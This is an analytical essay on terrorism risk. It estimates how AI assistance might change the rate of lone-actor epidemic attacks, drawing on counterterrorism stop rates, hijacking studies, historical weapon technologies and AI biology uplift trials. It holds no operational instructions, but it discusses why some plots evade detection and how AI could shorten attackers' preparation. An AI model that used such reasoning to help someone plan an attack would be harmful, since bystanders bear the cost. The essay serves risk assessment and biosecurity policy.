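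More people would probably attempt mass killing if it were easier. Righetti thinks someone who expects a 20 per cent chance of success after three months is more likely to start than someone who expects a 1 per cent chance after a year. In his scenario with AI help, he therefore doubles the radicalization rate for everyone except biology PhDs.

By his own reasoning, doubling the science graduates' rate may be too little. He gives PhDs ten times the graduates' rate, partly because PhDs are more likely to succeed. In the AI scenario, a science graduate's chance of completing the laboratory work rises from 1 per cent to 11 per cent, which is more than half a PhD's chance without AI. The graduates' rate should therefore more than double if ability accounts for much of the tenfold difference, but doubling may be about right if the difference comes mainly from years spent thinking about dangerous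 viruses. There are too few known cases to tell which explanation is better, so an estimate should include at least one version in which intent rises severalfold and another in which it doesn't change.

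## Allowing for counterterrorism and other defences

The historical record shows how many attacks happened while police, intelligence services and airport guards were trying to prevent them. To work out how many people tried, an analyst has to add back the attempts that defences stopped:

observed attacks = attempts × (1 − stop rate)

The stop rate is the share of serious attempts that defences prevent before anyone comes to harm. When defences are very good, few attempts get through, so a small fall in the stop rate can multiply the number of attacks. Suppose there are ten serious attempts a year and defences stop 90 per cent of them, so that one gets through. If the stop rate falls to 80 per cent, two get through, and attacks double even though no more people want to attack. A fall from 50 to 40 per cent would raise attacks only from five to six.

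This also makes it hard to infer the number of attempts from the number of attacks. One attack a year could mean five attempts with a stop rate of 80 per cent, or 100 with a stop rate of 99 per cent. The 55 years without an epidemic attack gave an upper bound of 5.5 per cent on the annual chance of one. If defences stopped nine in ten attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the record would be consistent with one such attempt about every two years.

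A rate based on past attacks already includes the effect of the defences of the time, so an analyst who uses it should adjust only for changes in defences since then. An analyst who uses a rate based on attempts, such as Righetti's radicalization rate, should adjust for the full effect of defences.

Foiling plots is only one of the ways in which defences reduce harm, and some of the others leave little trace:

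| Effect of defences | Term of the risk formula that changes | What appears in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Police foil a plot | Chance of success | Arrests and trials, if the authorities publish them |
| Somebody decides not to try | Attempts | Nothing directly; analysts must compare periods or places |
| An attacker switches target or weapon | Attempts, down for one kind of attack and up for another | A different kind of attack, usually with no sign of the original plan |
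| Doctors and rescuers limit the damage | Harm per success | A lower casualty count; analysts must estimate the deaths avoided |

The stop rate covers only foiled plots. Most of what researchers know about deterrence and switching comes from aircraft hijacking.

### Hijacking before and after passenger screening

Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counted eight hijackings of American airliners from 1961 to 1967, including failed attempts, and 124 from 1968 to 1972. In January 1973 the US government began requiring airlines to search all passengers and hand luggage for weapons. Only 11 more hijackings took place by the autumn of 1976, and the authorities caught every hijacker.

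Other things had changed too. Most early hijackers wanted to reach Cuba, but its appeal faded as Americans learned how it treated hijackers. The share of hijackers heading there fell from 96 per cent in 1969 to 25 per cent in 1972, and in February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to extradite or punish hijackers. In late 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in ransom and vanished. Seventeen people tried to copy him, but all failed, and the attempts had stopped by the end of 1972, before compulsory screening began.

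Landes used data from before 1973 to estimate that there would have been 41 to 60 additional hijackings without screening or any further rise in the chance of arrest, though he gives the upper figure as 67 in his concluding summary. He also tested whether hijacking was a passing fad, using foreign hijackings to measure the fad's strength. Halving that strength would have prevented about 20 American hijackings in the peak years, while raising the chance of arrest from 45 to 80 per cent would have prevented about 70.

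His totals imply that the annual number of hijackings fell by almost 90 per cent in the United States and by nearly 60 per cent elsewhere. American security therefore probably made a large difference, but some of the decline might have happened without it. The data also can't separate deterrence from detection at the security checkpoint, because the official count includes only hijackers who got past it. The count omits both people whom guards caught there with a gun and people who were deterred from trying.

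Terrorists may be harder to deter than other hijackers. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) studied attempts around the world and found that security measures reduced hijackings by people without terrorist aims but had no significant effect on those by terrorists. A hijacker who wants a free flight or a ransom has more reason to fear arrest than one who is ready to die.

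Successful hijackings also encouraged imitators. Dugan and colleagues describe earlier work by Holden, who estimated that each successful American hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, while failures led to none. At that rate, each original attempt would lead to three more in the long run if every attempt succeeded, but only 0.6 more if half did. A lower stop rate can therefore increase the number of attempts as well as the share that succeed. In the earlier example, attacks would more than double if people copied successful ones.

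Some attackers respond to security measures by switching to other kinds of attack. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. Fortifying embassies led to fewer sieges and more assassinations. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other complicated attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings about one for one.

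CrimeSolutions, a US government guide to research on crime prevention, summarises a review of five studies of airport security. On average, tighter security led to about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more attacks of other kinds, with no significant change in the total. Four of the studies used data from within the same two decades, so the five results are not all independent. Counting attacks also ignores how deadly they are. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that attackers who switched from protected buildings to people may have carried out fewer attacks but caused more suffering.

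These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Dugan and colleagues. If metal detectors did not reduce terrorist hijackings, there were few displaced hijackers to account for the increase in other attacks. The evidence that security reduces the type of attack it targets is stronger than the evidence about what terrorists do instead.

Defences against biological weapons could send attackers back to bombs, as happened after some of the abandoned CBRN plots in START's database. An estimate of epidemic risk should count that as a reduction, even though the bombs may still kill people. Attackers could also switch from bombs and guns to biological weapons. The difficulty of biological weapons has probably discouraged this, but if AI made them easier to produce, better protection against bombs and guns could push more attackers towards them.

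### Foiled plots

Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016) points out that most terrorist attempts fail or are foiled, so completed attacks give an incomplete picture. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) examines 121 plots since 1993. It classes a plot as failed if the plotters made a mistake or changed their minds, and as foiled if someone else intervened. The authorities or members of the public foiled 82 per cent of the plots at least in part. Only 15 plots succeeded completely, and another ten in part.

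That 82 per cent is probably too high an estimate of the chance that defences will stop a plot. In 12 cases the authorities knew of a plot from an early stage and let it run until the last moment. In most of these, undercover officers had supplied fake weapons, and some of the plotters might never have found real ones. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, reports that organisations tracking terrorism prosecutions consider the government's claims about foiled plots exaggerated. The total also leaves out plots that collapsed without anyone noticing, and including them would lower the share foiled.

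*The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) studied American extremists of all ideologies from 1990 to 2021. Of the plots intended to kill or injure at least four people, police foiled 64 per cent, and another 8 per cent failed because of mistakes or faulty weapons. The attackers used a weapon in the remaining 28 per cent, but only 9 per cent of all the plots caused four or more casualties.

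So police stopped about 64 of every 100 such plots and missed 36, of which only nine achieved their aim. Policing cut the number of plots that could succeed by a factor of nearly three, and the attackers' shortcomings, their victims' resistance and luck cut it by a further factor of four. An analyst who attributed all 91 failures to defences would greatly overestimate how often defences stop plots.

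The share of all plots, including those against property, that achieved their aims fell from 48 per cent in the 1990s to 25 per cent in the most recent decade. Better policing may explain part of this, but extremists also turned from property crimes, which usually succeed, to mass-casualty attacks, which usually fail. The share that police foiled rose only from 41 to 42 per cent in the decade after 2001, although the FBI had almost tripled its number of terrorism task forces by 2005. It rose to 56 per cent in the following decade.

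To foil a plot, police usually need somebody to notice it. They learned of about a third of the mass-casualty plots they foiled from members of the community, and a quarter from informants or undercover officers. When a plotter has no accomplices, fewer people have a chance to notice. In START's study, 63 per cent of people classed as definite or possible lone wolves had some success (apparently 12 out of 19), compared with about 13 per cent of all other plots.

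*Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States* (Smith, Roberts and colleagues, 2014) compared lone actors with members of groups in 264 completed or prevented incidents since 1980. Lone actors averaged more than 1,900 days between their first known preparation and their arrest, compared with 370 for group members. Lone actors also carried out 2.5 known preparatory acts per incident, compared with 8.4 for groups. Many of the groups' acts were meetings, which police can infiltrate.

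This does not mean that lone actors spent five years preparing an attack. Smith and colleagues found no difference in planning time between them and other terrorists. Lone actors made up 6 per cent of the terrorists but were responsible for a quarter of the incidents, so some must have attacked repeatedly before their arrest. A few people who, like Ted Kaczynski, stayed free for many years could also raise the average a great deal. But the data cover only people whom federal prosecutors charged, so they leave out anyone who was never caught.

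Lone actors' success also depends on their choice of weapon. START found that armed assaults were more common among the successful plots and bombings among the foiled ones. A gunman can attack with little preparation, whereas someone trying to cause an epidemic would need equipment, materials and months of work. A lone biological attacker would therefore probably be easier to detect than a lone gunman, though perhaps harder than a group.

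### Whether security explains the quiet

Jihadists have killed far fewer people in the United States since 2001 than many experts expected. Brookings' *Why aren't Americans more resilient in the face of terrorism* gives three possible reasons: security at home, counterterrorism abroad, and a limited number of incompetent terrorists. If security is the main reason, the low number of attacks understates the threat.

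Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar, considers American counterterrorism effective at preventing attacks at home. In Georgetown University's *25 years after September 11, terrorism scholars reflect*, he says only one plot directed from abroad has succeeded since the 2001 attacks: a 2019 shooting at a naval air station in Florida that killed three people. His colleague Daniel Byman agrees that the death toll has been much lower than people feared, but thinks many of the security measures were unnecessary.

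In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) argue that terrorists are few and mostly inept. In the 12 years after September 11, they found 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the United States, with 19 deaths in total. Some plotters hoped to destroy airports or topple large buildings but had no realistic way to do so.

Mueller and Stewart also ask how many attacks there would have to be for the extra security to be worth its cost:

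break-even attacks per year = annual cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

They estimate that annual spending on domestic counterterrorism rose by $75 billion after 2001, and assume that this removed half the risk. An attack like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing costs about $500 million, so the spending would break even only if there would be 300 such attacks a year without any defences. For attacks like September 11, at $200 billion each, the break-even rate is three every four years.

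The FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget would pay for itself if it prevented one attack like September 11 every 60 years. Mueller and Stewart also consider reinforced cockpit doors worthwhile, but they think air marshals and full-body scanners add very little protection for their cost.

One objection is that security may have prevented attacks the public never hears about. Mueller and Stewart reply that agencies like to publicise their successes. When the journalist Dana Priest asked officials for even general details of secret foiled plots, she received nothing. Mueller and Stewart also doubt that deterrence does much to explain why attacks are rare, because a determined attacker can easily find an unprotected target, and because there were few plots in the months after September 11, before most of the new security was in place.

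These are good arguments about guns and bombs, but Mueller and Stewart's cost test can give a different answer for epidemics. Righetti estimates that lone actors would cause an average of about 2,000 epidemic deaths a year without AI, although no such attack has happened. Mueller and Stewart value a life at $6–7 million, so that is a loss of about $13 billion a year. If the estimate is right, a defence that halved the risk would be worth more than $6 billion a year.

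Both explanations predict few attacks, so periods when defences weaken would provide better evidence. Hoffman says the American counterterrorism system is "fraying" because many experienced staff have left over the past 18 months. If security has been holding back many capable attackers, a larger share of plots should now succeed. If attackers are few and inept, the number of successful attacks should change little. The results will be harder to interpret if the number of people who want to attack changes at the same time.

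Case files could also help by showing what foiled plotters were able to do before an informant offered them anything. The results of plots that police missed could help too. Jensen and colleagues' figures give each side some support, since police foiled most mass-casualty plots but three-quarters of those they missed still fell short. Terrorists rarely carry out lone gun attacks, even though such attacks are easy to prepare and often succeed, which supports Mueller and Stewart's view.

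A history of bungled plots is less reassuring about AI misuse than a history of very few attempts, because AI could make inept attackers more competent.

### Applying past stop rates to attackers with AI

Righetti's model includes the chance that an attacker with the necessary laboratory skills is stopped. In his summary, he puts this at 67 per cent for people with doctorates in laboratory biology and 33 per cent for everyone else. But his totals fit better if these are the shares who get through, which would mean that a third of the experts and two-thirds of the others are stopped. It would also be strange if experts were stopped twice as often as the others.

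The summary lists the same percentages for the scenario with AI, although AI in that scenario also helps attackers plan. By saving attackers time, AI could lower the stop rate even if it gave no help with secrecy. Suppose a plotter has a 5 per cent chance of coming to police attention each month. If AI shortened the work from a year to three months, the share of plotters police found would fall from 46 to 14 per cent.

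AI could also reduce the need for accomplices. Jensen and colleagues found that plots were much less likely to succeed when the plotters tried to recruit others or made threats. Defences that rely on informants, intercepted messages or unusual purchases may therefore be less likely to detect someone working alone with AI.

Other defences may become stronger. AI companies can monitor how people use their models, and firms that make genetic material can screen orders and customers. These checks could detect a person who has told nobody about a plan. Analysts cannot calculate from the record of past biological attacks how many these checks would stop, so they have to rely on tests and expert forecasts.

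Suppose police stop 60 of every 100 lone plotters without AI, but only 40 once plotters use it. The number who get through rises from 40 to 60. If the newer checks stop half of those 60, only 30 get through, fewer than before AI. If they stop a fifth, 48 get through. This assumes that the checks work as well on plotters whom police miss as on those they catch. If the checks mainly catch careless plotters whom police would have found anyway, they will add less protection.

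Vaccines, treatment and faster detection of outbreaks would reduce deaths after a release but leave the stop rate unchanged. They could also keep some outbreaks from growing into epidemics. An analyst should include these benefits in the terms for the spread of disease and the harm it causes, and not count them again as attacks prevented.

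## Checking what earlier technologies did to terrorism

If difficulty has kept mass-casualty attacks rare, they should have become more common when new technologies made them easier. Technology has made violence easier several times in the past 150 years, so analysts can check whether attacks then became more frequent or deadlier. Dynamite gave attackers a better explosive, online manuals taught some of the skills they lacked, drones made attacks from the air cheap, and ramming a crowd with a car required only the idea.

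The best-known attempt to learn from such cases is *Power to the People*, a book by the international security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin. *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin, 2020) summarises the theory behind it. Governments or specialists control access to "closed" technologies, such as nuclear weapons and radar, while anyone can buy "open" ones, experiment with them and find new uses for them. Cronin classes smartphones, small drones, gene-editing tools and simple forms of AI as open. She therefore thinks the best guide to the present is the late nineteenth century, when amateurs worked on radios, aircraft and explosives.

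*Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes 2020), a review of Cronin's book, lists the qualities that Cronin thinks terrorists look for in a weapon. It should be accessible, cheap, simple, effective, and easy to carry and hide. It also helps if it has symbolic power and works well with other technologies. In *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues 2021), a discussion of the book with its author, the reviewer Deborah Avant objected that nearly all these qualities also make a technology useful for harmless purposes. The list helps explain why a weapon caught on, but many products that terrorists have ignored also fit it.

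### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. It was more powerful than gunpowder and much safer to handle than nitroglycerin, and competitors soon sold as many as 125 varieties. Governments were reluctant to restrict it because mining and railway companies badly wanted it. Armies had little use for it, so terrorists were ahead of them in making small bombs.

Terrorists still took about 14 years to adopt dynamite widely. Russian revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II with homemade bombs in 1881. At about the same time, the Fenians, Irish nationalists with a base in the United States, began bombing British cities. History Ireland's *‘Scientific warfare or the quickest way to liberate Ireland’* describes the hope that cheap bombs could arm thousands of Fenians without weapons from foreign governments.

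The Fenians' dynamite campaign of 1881 to 1885 injured 98 people and killed only three, all of them bombers, according to the *List of terrorist incidents*. Whelehan's *The Dynamiters* reports that many of the bombs failed to explode. Three went off almost together at Parliament and the Tower of London in January 1885, but they injured few people, and the chamber of the House of Commons was empty. A single gunpowder bomb did more harm in December 1867, before the Fenians had dynamite, when it killed 12 people and injured 120 at Clerkenwell prison in London.

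A better explosive did not make these attacks deadlier, but the Fenians mostly weren't trying to kill people. They chose symbolic buildings and wanted to disrupt British economic life. Their campaign shows that a new weapon can spread among people who don't want mass casualties. It is weak evidence about what people who did want them could have done with dynamite.

Some anarchists wanted mass casualties, but anarchist attacks killed relatively few people. *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* (Jensen, 2009) counts at least 160 people killed and about 500 injured by anarchists outside Russia between 1880 and 1914. That count averages fewer than five deaths a year and includes victims of guns and daggers. The historian John Merriman, cited in *Ère des attentats*, puts the worldwide toll for the 1890s at no more than 60 dead and 200 injured. According to the magazine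 Overland, the 1893 bombing of Barcelona's opera house killed 20 people, at least a third of the deaths in Merriman's total.

Anarchists are better remembered for assassinating rulers, and they often did this without dynamite. One killed the French president with a knife in 1894, and another shot the king of Italy in 1900. The historian Randall Law considers the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century to be the violence of the Ku Klux Klan and other white supremacists after the American Civil War. That campaign didn't depend on dynamite either, and much of it took the form of lynching.

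Cronin's data cover bombings of all kinds. Hammes reports that Cronin found 1,291, the vast majority within 150 miles of a factory making high explosives. Cronin takes this as a sign that attacks followed the spread of production. But manufacturers wanted to be near mines, railways and ports, and much of the industrial world was probably within 150 miles of such a factory. To show that supply mattered, an analyst would need to compare places with similar populations and levels of unrest but different access to explosives.

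The number of bombings almost certainly rose, but by an unknown factor, because there is no comparable count for the years before 1867. The later counts are also uncertain. Hammes gives 216 bombings by anarchists and trade unionists in the United States from 1867 to 1934, about three a year, but he also cites a 1908 newspaper report of one bombing a month in Chicago alone. The national figure must leave out many bombings, perhaps because criminals or unknown people carried them out.

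Russia is the best evidence that something other than explosives determined the level of violence. Revolutionaries there had used bombs since at least 1881, but Jensen finds no anarchist terrorism in the country before the revolution of 1905, when the state temporarily lost control. Political killers murdered about 4,000 people in 1906 and 1907, and one historian estimates that anarchists were responsible for at least half. That means anarchists killed about 1,000 people a year in Russia, roughly 200 times the rate for the rest of the world, even though people elsewhere could get the same weapons.

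Anarchist violence varied for local reasons in other countries too. Argentina had many anarchist immigrants but no anarchist attacks in the 1890s, then had an outbreak in 1909 and 1910. Jensen concludes that national traditions of violence and social conditions did more than anarchist ideology to start the wave.

Cronin thinks regulation also made a difference. She says controls reduced dynamite bombings in Europe, while the United States failed to regulate and bombings continued there until the government dealt with the grievances behind them. Jensen's dates only partly fit this account. Britain, Germany, Austria and Belgium passed explosives laws between 1883 and 1886. The 1890s were much more violent, and the violence was worst in countries such as France, Spain and Italy, whose main laws came later. But Belgium had bombings in the 1890s despite its law, and Jensen attributes Britain's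 relative calm to stable institutions, strong trade unions and good policing.

### Vehicle bombs and automatic rifles

In 1920 a bomb in a horse-drawn wagon killed 30 people on Wall Street and wounded more than 300. Anyone could have copied the attack with explosives and a vehicle, both of which remained on sale, yet vehicle bombs became common only about 50 years later. *‘I did my bit’* (Miller and Hayward, 2019) quotes the writer Mike Davis, who describes a "steep, almost exponential" rise in the last third of the twentieth century. The delay was probably due to the lack of the idea, or of an organisation that wanted to use it.

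A vehicle can carry far more explosive than a person can. The truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people in 1995, 14 times as many as the Clerkenwell bomb. Of the technologies considered here, vehicle bombs most clearly made the worst attacks deadlier. The average death toll changed much less. In the data that Clauset and colleagues used, which begin in 1968 and so cover most of the steep rise Davis describes, the average deadly attack killed about four people.

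The AK-47, or Kalashnikov, began as a closed technology. The Soviet army adopted it in the late 1940s and kept it secret until 1956, when newspapers printed a photograph of a Hungarian insurgent holding one. Soviet leaders then shared it with their allies, and within a few years factories in China, Egypt and eastern Europe were making it. The rifle was cheap, reliable and easy to use, so small groups could match government troops at close range.

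Cronin cites a study that found rebels won 34.9 per cent of their wars between 1900 and 1949 and 55 per cent after 1950. She says the Kalashnikov is only one reason for the increase. The end of the European empires and the arming of rebels by both superpowers may well explain more of it. The study covers wars, not terrorist attacks, and her estimate that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people a year must consist mostly of deaths in war and crime. Neither the study nor the estimate shows whether the rifle led terrorists to attack more often or to kill more people in each attack.

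### Online manuals, drones and printed guns

Written instructions are the closest precedent for advice from an AI model. Printed weapons manuals have circulated since the nineteenth century, and the internet made them free and easy to find. In 2010 al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen began publishing an English-language online magazine that included instructions for attacks. The brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013, killing three people, used one of its articles.

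Jihadist attacks in the West at least tripled in the 2010s, but online instructions don't account for the whole increase. The same websites carried propaganda, and Islamic State's victories in Iraq and Syria attracted recruits. Many of the attackers used knives, guns or vehicles and needed no instructions. Online contact was easy, but persuading somebody still took a lot of work. Jennifer Spindel, another reviewer in Law and colleagues' roundtable, points out that one Islamic State recruiter reportedly spent up to seven hours a day talking to a single young woman on Skype.

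If instructions alone led to only a limited increase in attacks with simple weapons, that is some evidence against a large effect from an AI model that repeats what is already in print. It is weaker evidence about a model that can find a user's mistakes.

Small commercial drones spread faster. They became widely available in the early 2010s, and by 2017 Islamic State was attacking Iraqi forces with both bought and homemade drones. Hammes reports 70 drone missions in one 24-hour period, which almost stopped the Iraqi army from moving. Between 2015 and 2017, separatists in Ukraine used small drones to set fire to four ammunition depots, destroying hundreds of thousands of tons of ammunition.

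These attackers were armed organisations fighting wars, and they had territory, workshops and many chances to practise. Individuals have had less success. In 2011 a physics graduate from Massachusetts planned to attack the Pentagon with a remote-controlled aircraft, but the authorities arrested him first. The drone record suggests that a cheaper tool can help a capable organisation within a few years but does little for people acting alone.

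Files for a complete 3D-printed pistol first appeared online in 2013, and extremists have shared such designs on encrypted platforms. In principle, printing removes a material barrier, because the owner doesn't need a gun dealer. But no wave of attacks comparable to the others has followed. In 2019, an attacker in the German city of Halle, whose homemade weapons included printed parts, killed two people after failing to get into a synagogue. Printing removes a barrier only where other guns are hard to get, and an American who wants to carry out a mass shooting can usually buy a better weapon.

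### Vehicle ramming

Cars have been common in rich countries for about a century, and a driver needs no special skill to hit a crowd. Yet *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025) lists only 324 such attacks between 1964 and July 2025, 270 of them from 2013 onwards. That is about one a year before 2013 and 21 a year afterwards. Researchers have probably missed some early cases, but an undercount is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference. Miller and Hayward's separate database of 125 attacks from 1999 to 2017 also shows only scattered cases before 2014.

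The wave of vehicle attacks began in Israel and the West Bank and soon reached Europe and North America. Jenkins and Butterworth note in *Smashing into Crowds* that jihadists had been urging their followers to use vehicles since 2010. Miller and Hayward think propaganda is too simple an explanation, since many attackers were not jihadists. They argue that people copied the act itself after seeing it in the news. In June 2017 a man from Cardiff, who had shown no earlier interest in extremism, drove a van into Muslims outside a London mosque. He called it revenge for the London Bridge attack, in which jihadists had driven a van into pedestrians about two weeks earlier.

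Imitation explains why the attacks came in clusters and why people with opposing beliefs used the same method, but not why the copying started in 2014 rather than after an earlier attack. Better security may have made bombings harder, although Miller and Hayward doubt that this accounts for the Israeli wave. No new capability arrived in 2014. A method can be available for decades without attracting much interest and then spread within a few years.

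Most rammings kill few people. The 270 recent attacks killed 480, an average of 1.8 each, and 86 of those deaths came from the 2016 truck attack in Nice. The driver had rented the truck for a few thousand euros, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Into the Crowd*. Terrorists killed 99 people with vehicles in Western countries in 2016, more than with bombs, guns and knives combined, but 98 of them died in Nice and at a Christmas market in Berlin. Projecting the 2016 toll forward would have badly overestimated later deaths.

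Jenkins and Butterworth ask why there aren't more vehicle rammings when they are so easy. One reason they give is the danger to the driver, since police or others killed more than a quarter of the attackers. Another possible reason is that few people want to carry one out. The United States had 85 attacks in about twelve and a half years among some 230 million licensed drivers, or roughly one a year for every 35 million drivers.

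That rate is about the same as Righetti's radicalization rate for science graduates, one in 33 million. His rate looks too high, because an attempt in his model takes at least a month while ramming takes minutes, so fewer people should be willing to make one. The ramming count leaves out foiled plots and attacks on people the driver knew, but equal rates would still be surprising.

The rammings also offer some support for Amodei's worry about disturbed loners. In rich countries outside Israel, 77 per cent of the attackers since 1964 had unknown motives or may have been mentally ill. People with no organisation or cause do attack strangers when the method is easy enough. But the rammings can't show whether such people would keep working for months on something difficult.

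### Cheaper biotechnology

The barriers to working in biology have also fallen. The price of made-to-order DNA has dropped roughly a hundredfold since the early 2000s, and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, introduced in 2012, made it much easier to alter living things. Many more students and companies now use techniques that were once limited to a few specialised laboratories.

Biotechnology became cheaper, but no wave of biological attacks followed. START's CBRN database records no attack or attempt since 2011 with any biological agent other than a toxin, so even small, crude attacks seem to have become rarer. This record is fairly good evidence that cheaper biotechnology did not make small, crude attacks more common.

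The absence of epidemic attacks in the 20 years to 2024 is poor evidence about whether cheaper biotechnology raised the risk, because such attacks would be rare even if the risk had grown a great deal. At Righetti's baseline of 0.15 per cent a year, the chance of no epidemic attack in that period is 97 per cent. If cheaper biotechnology had raised the risk tenfold, to 1.5 per cent a year, the chance would still be 74 per cent. The absence of an attack is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if the risk did not change as if it rose tenfold.

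One explanation for the lack of attacks is that practical skill remained scarce. Ouagrham-Gormley's work on tacit knowledge suggests this, because access to cheaper DNA doesn't give anyone the skill to grow an organism or notice that an experiment has gone wrong. The contrast with dynamite supports her argument. Nobel's factories did the dangerous chemistry, so a bomber could buy the finished product and needed only the skill to use it. DNA is only an ingredient, and the buyer still has to do most of the difficult work.

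The other explanation is that not enough time has passed. Terrorists took about 14 years to adopt dynamite, half a century to adopt vehicle bombs and most of a century to adopt vehicle ramming. CRISPR has been available for only about 14 years. The explanation is less convincing for DNA synthesis, which has been getting cheaper for more than 20 years, but the delays vary so much that 20 years without terrorists adopting it can't rule the explanation out. It also applies to AI chatbots, which reached the public in late 2022, so the absence of a mass-casualty attack that depended on one is weak evidence about their eventual effect.

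If attacks have been rare because they require skill, the risk should rise once AI can replace a good part of that skill, whether or not anybody has set an example. If the idea has not caught on, better AI might change little until somebody succeeds, and several attempts could then follow quickly. Attacks could also be rare because few terrorists are interested in them, in which case neither better advice nor a first success would matter as much.

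### The range of past effects

| Technology | Main barrier lowered | Available from | Delay before wide use | Number of attacks | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | Material | 1867 | About 14 years | Rose by an unknown factor | Usually few; 20 in Barcelona |
| Vehicle bombs | Idea | 1920 | About 50 years | Rose steeply | Low on average for all terrorism; 168 in Oklahoma City |
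| Kalashnikov rifles | Material and cost | After 1956 | A few years for mass production; unclear for terrorism | Unknown; rebels won 1.6 times as often | Unknown |
| Online instructions | Skill | 2010 for al-Qaeda's magazine | About 3 years to the Boston bombing | Jihadist attacks in the West at least tripled, for several reasons | 3 in Boston |
| Small drones | Cost | Early 2010s | About 5 years, mainly in wars | Rose sharply in wars | Unknown |
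| Printed guns | Material | 2013 | No wave so far | No clear change | 2 in Halle |
| Vehicle ramming | Idea | Early 20th century | Most of a century | Rose about twentyfold | 1.8 on average; 86 in Nice |
| Cheaper DNA and gene editing | Material and cost | Early 2000s | No wave so far | No increase | No successful mass-casualty attack |

Where the change in attack frequency can be estimated, it ranges from none to about a twentyfold increase, and only vehicle ramming is near the top. Ramming started from about one attack a year and needed no skill, so it is a poor model for a project that takes months. More typically, attacks increased threefold or less, and even those increases usually had other causes as well. Average deaths per attack seem to have changed little, but the worst attacks became perhaps ten times deadlier.

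A range from no change to a twentyfold increase in Righetti's baseline would give an annual probability of 0.15 to 3 per cent for an epidemic caused by a lone actor. The top of that range should serve only as an extreme case. The figures for deaths don't apply to epidemics, because none of these weapons could spread from one victim to another.

Even this range is probably too high for new technologies in general, because people remember the ones that mattered. When Avant asked why Cronin had chosen dynamite and the Kalashnikov, Cronin replied that her book was "not designed to be a randomized examination of all lethal technologies" and that she wanted to know why two standout weapons had such a large effect. She also discusses explosives that never caught on in the same way, such as guncotton and gelignite. Her approach is a sensible way to study how weapons spread, but it can't show how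 often a new technology leads to more terrorism.

Suppose that 20 inventions each made some kind of attack easier, and that two of them led to ten times as many attacks while the other 18 had no effect. A historian who studied only the famous two would expect a tenfold increase from the next invention, but the average across all 20 is less than twofold. A fairer test would list the technologies that met Cronin's criteria when they first went on sale, then count how many led to a wave of attacks within, for example, 30 years. Cars would be on that list, and for most of their history they would have counted as a technology that didn't lead to a wave.

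AI companies may also be able to see more of how their products are used than the makers of some older technologies could. Spindel notes that Nobel collected no information about who used dynamite, whereas drones from the Chinese company DJI sent location data back to the manufacturer. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can likewise watch for misuse, so the history of dynamite may overstate how freely attackers could use such a model. The comparison with dynamite fits better when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because the company then sees much less of how the model is used.

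## Measuring how much AI helps a would-be attacker

Evidence from earlier technologies supports a wide range of estimates for how much AI might change the risk of attacks. Researchers can narrow that range by testing people with and without an AI model. The results justify raising a historical success rate only if people do better with the model than with the internet alone, because recent attackers already had the internet. Even a model that can answer a wide range of biology questions may give its users no information they couldn't have found with a search engine.

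The participants in a trial need to resemble the attackers in question, since a tool that greatly helps a beginner may do little for a virologist. The task should also resemble the real work, but researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless laboratory work, written plans or exam questions. Laboratory trials are the most realistic but slow to run, so most of the evidence comes from written plans and exam questions.

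### Written tests

In 2024 the evidence mostly favoured sceptics. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin and colleagues, December 2024) argued that research on the subject was immature and often speculative, and that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes two early trials that supported this view. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave them at most a slight, non-significant advantage over the internet. The research organisation RAND had people write attack plans with and without a language model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were.

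Models soon improved. In April 2025 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology experiments. Virologists answering questions in their own specialities got 22.1 per cent right, as Chan and colleagues report, while the best model, OpenAI's o3, got 43.8 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts. By September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was scoring 58 per cent.

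The marking exaggerates these gaps. Each question offers several statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it picks out every true one. Someone who judged each of six statements correctly 78 per cent of the time would get about 22 per cent of whole questions right, while someone who did so 87 per cent of the time would get about 43 per cent. A moderate advantage in judgement can therefore double the score, although small advantages also add up in a real experiment with many steps.

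A model's test score doesn't show whether a beginner could make use of the model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based tasks, some with mid-2025 models and some with only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1 per cent with only the internet and 27.7 per cent with the models, which was slightly above the experts' average. Across all the tasks, novices' accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and just over 17 per cent with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

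That is still a large gain, but only ten people answered the written questions, and the experts had at most half an hour for each one. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices must sometimes have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key research paper for one long task, on which novices scored 58 per cent without AI and 53 per cent with it. Missing instructions and model refusals make that result less reliable, but it suggests that much of AI's benefit on other tasks came from helping novices find the right information.

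### The Active Site trial

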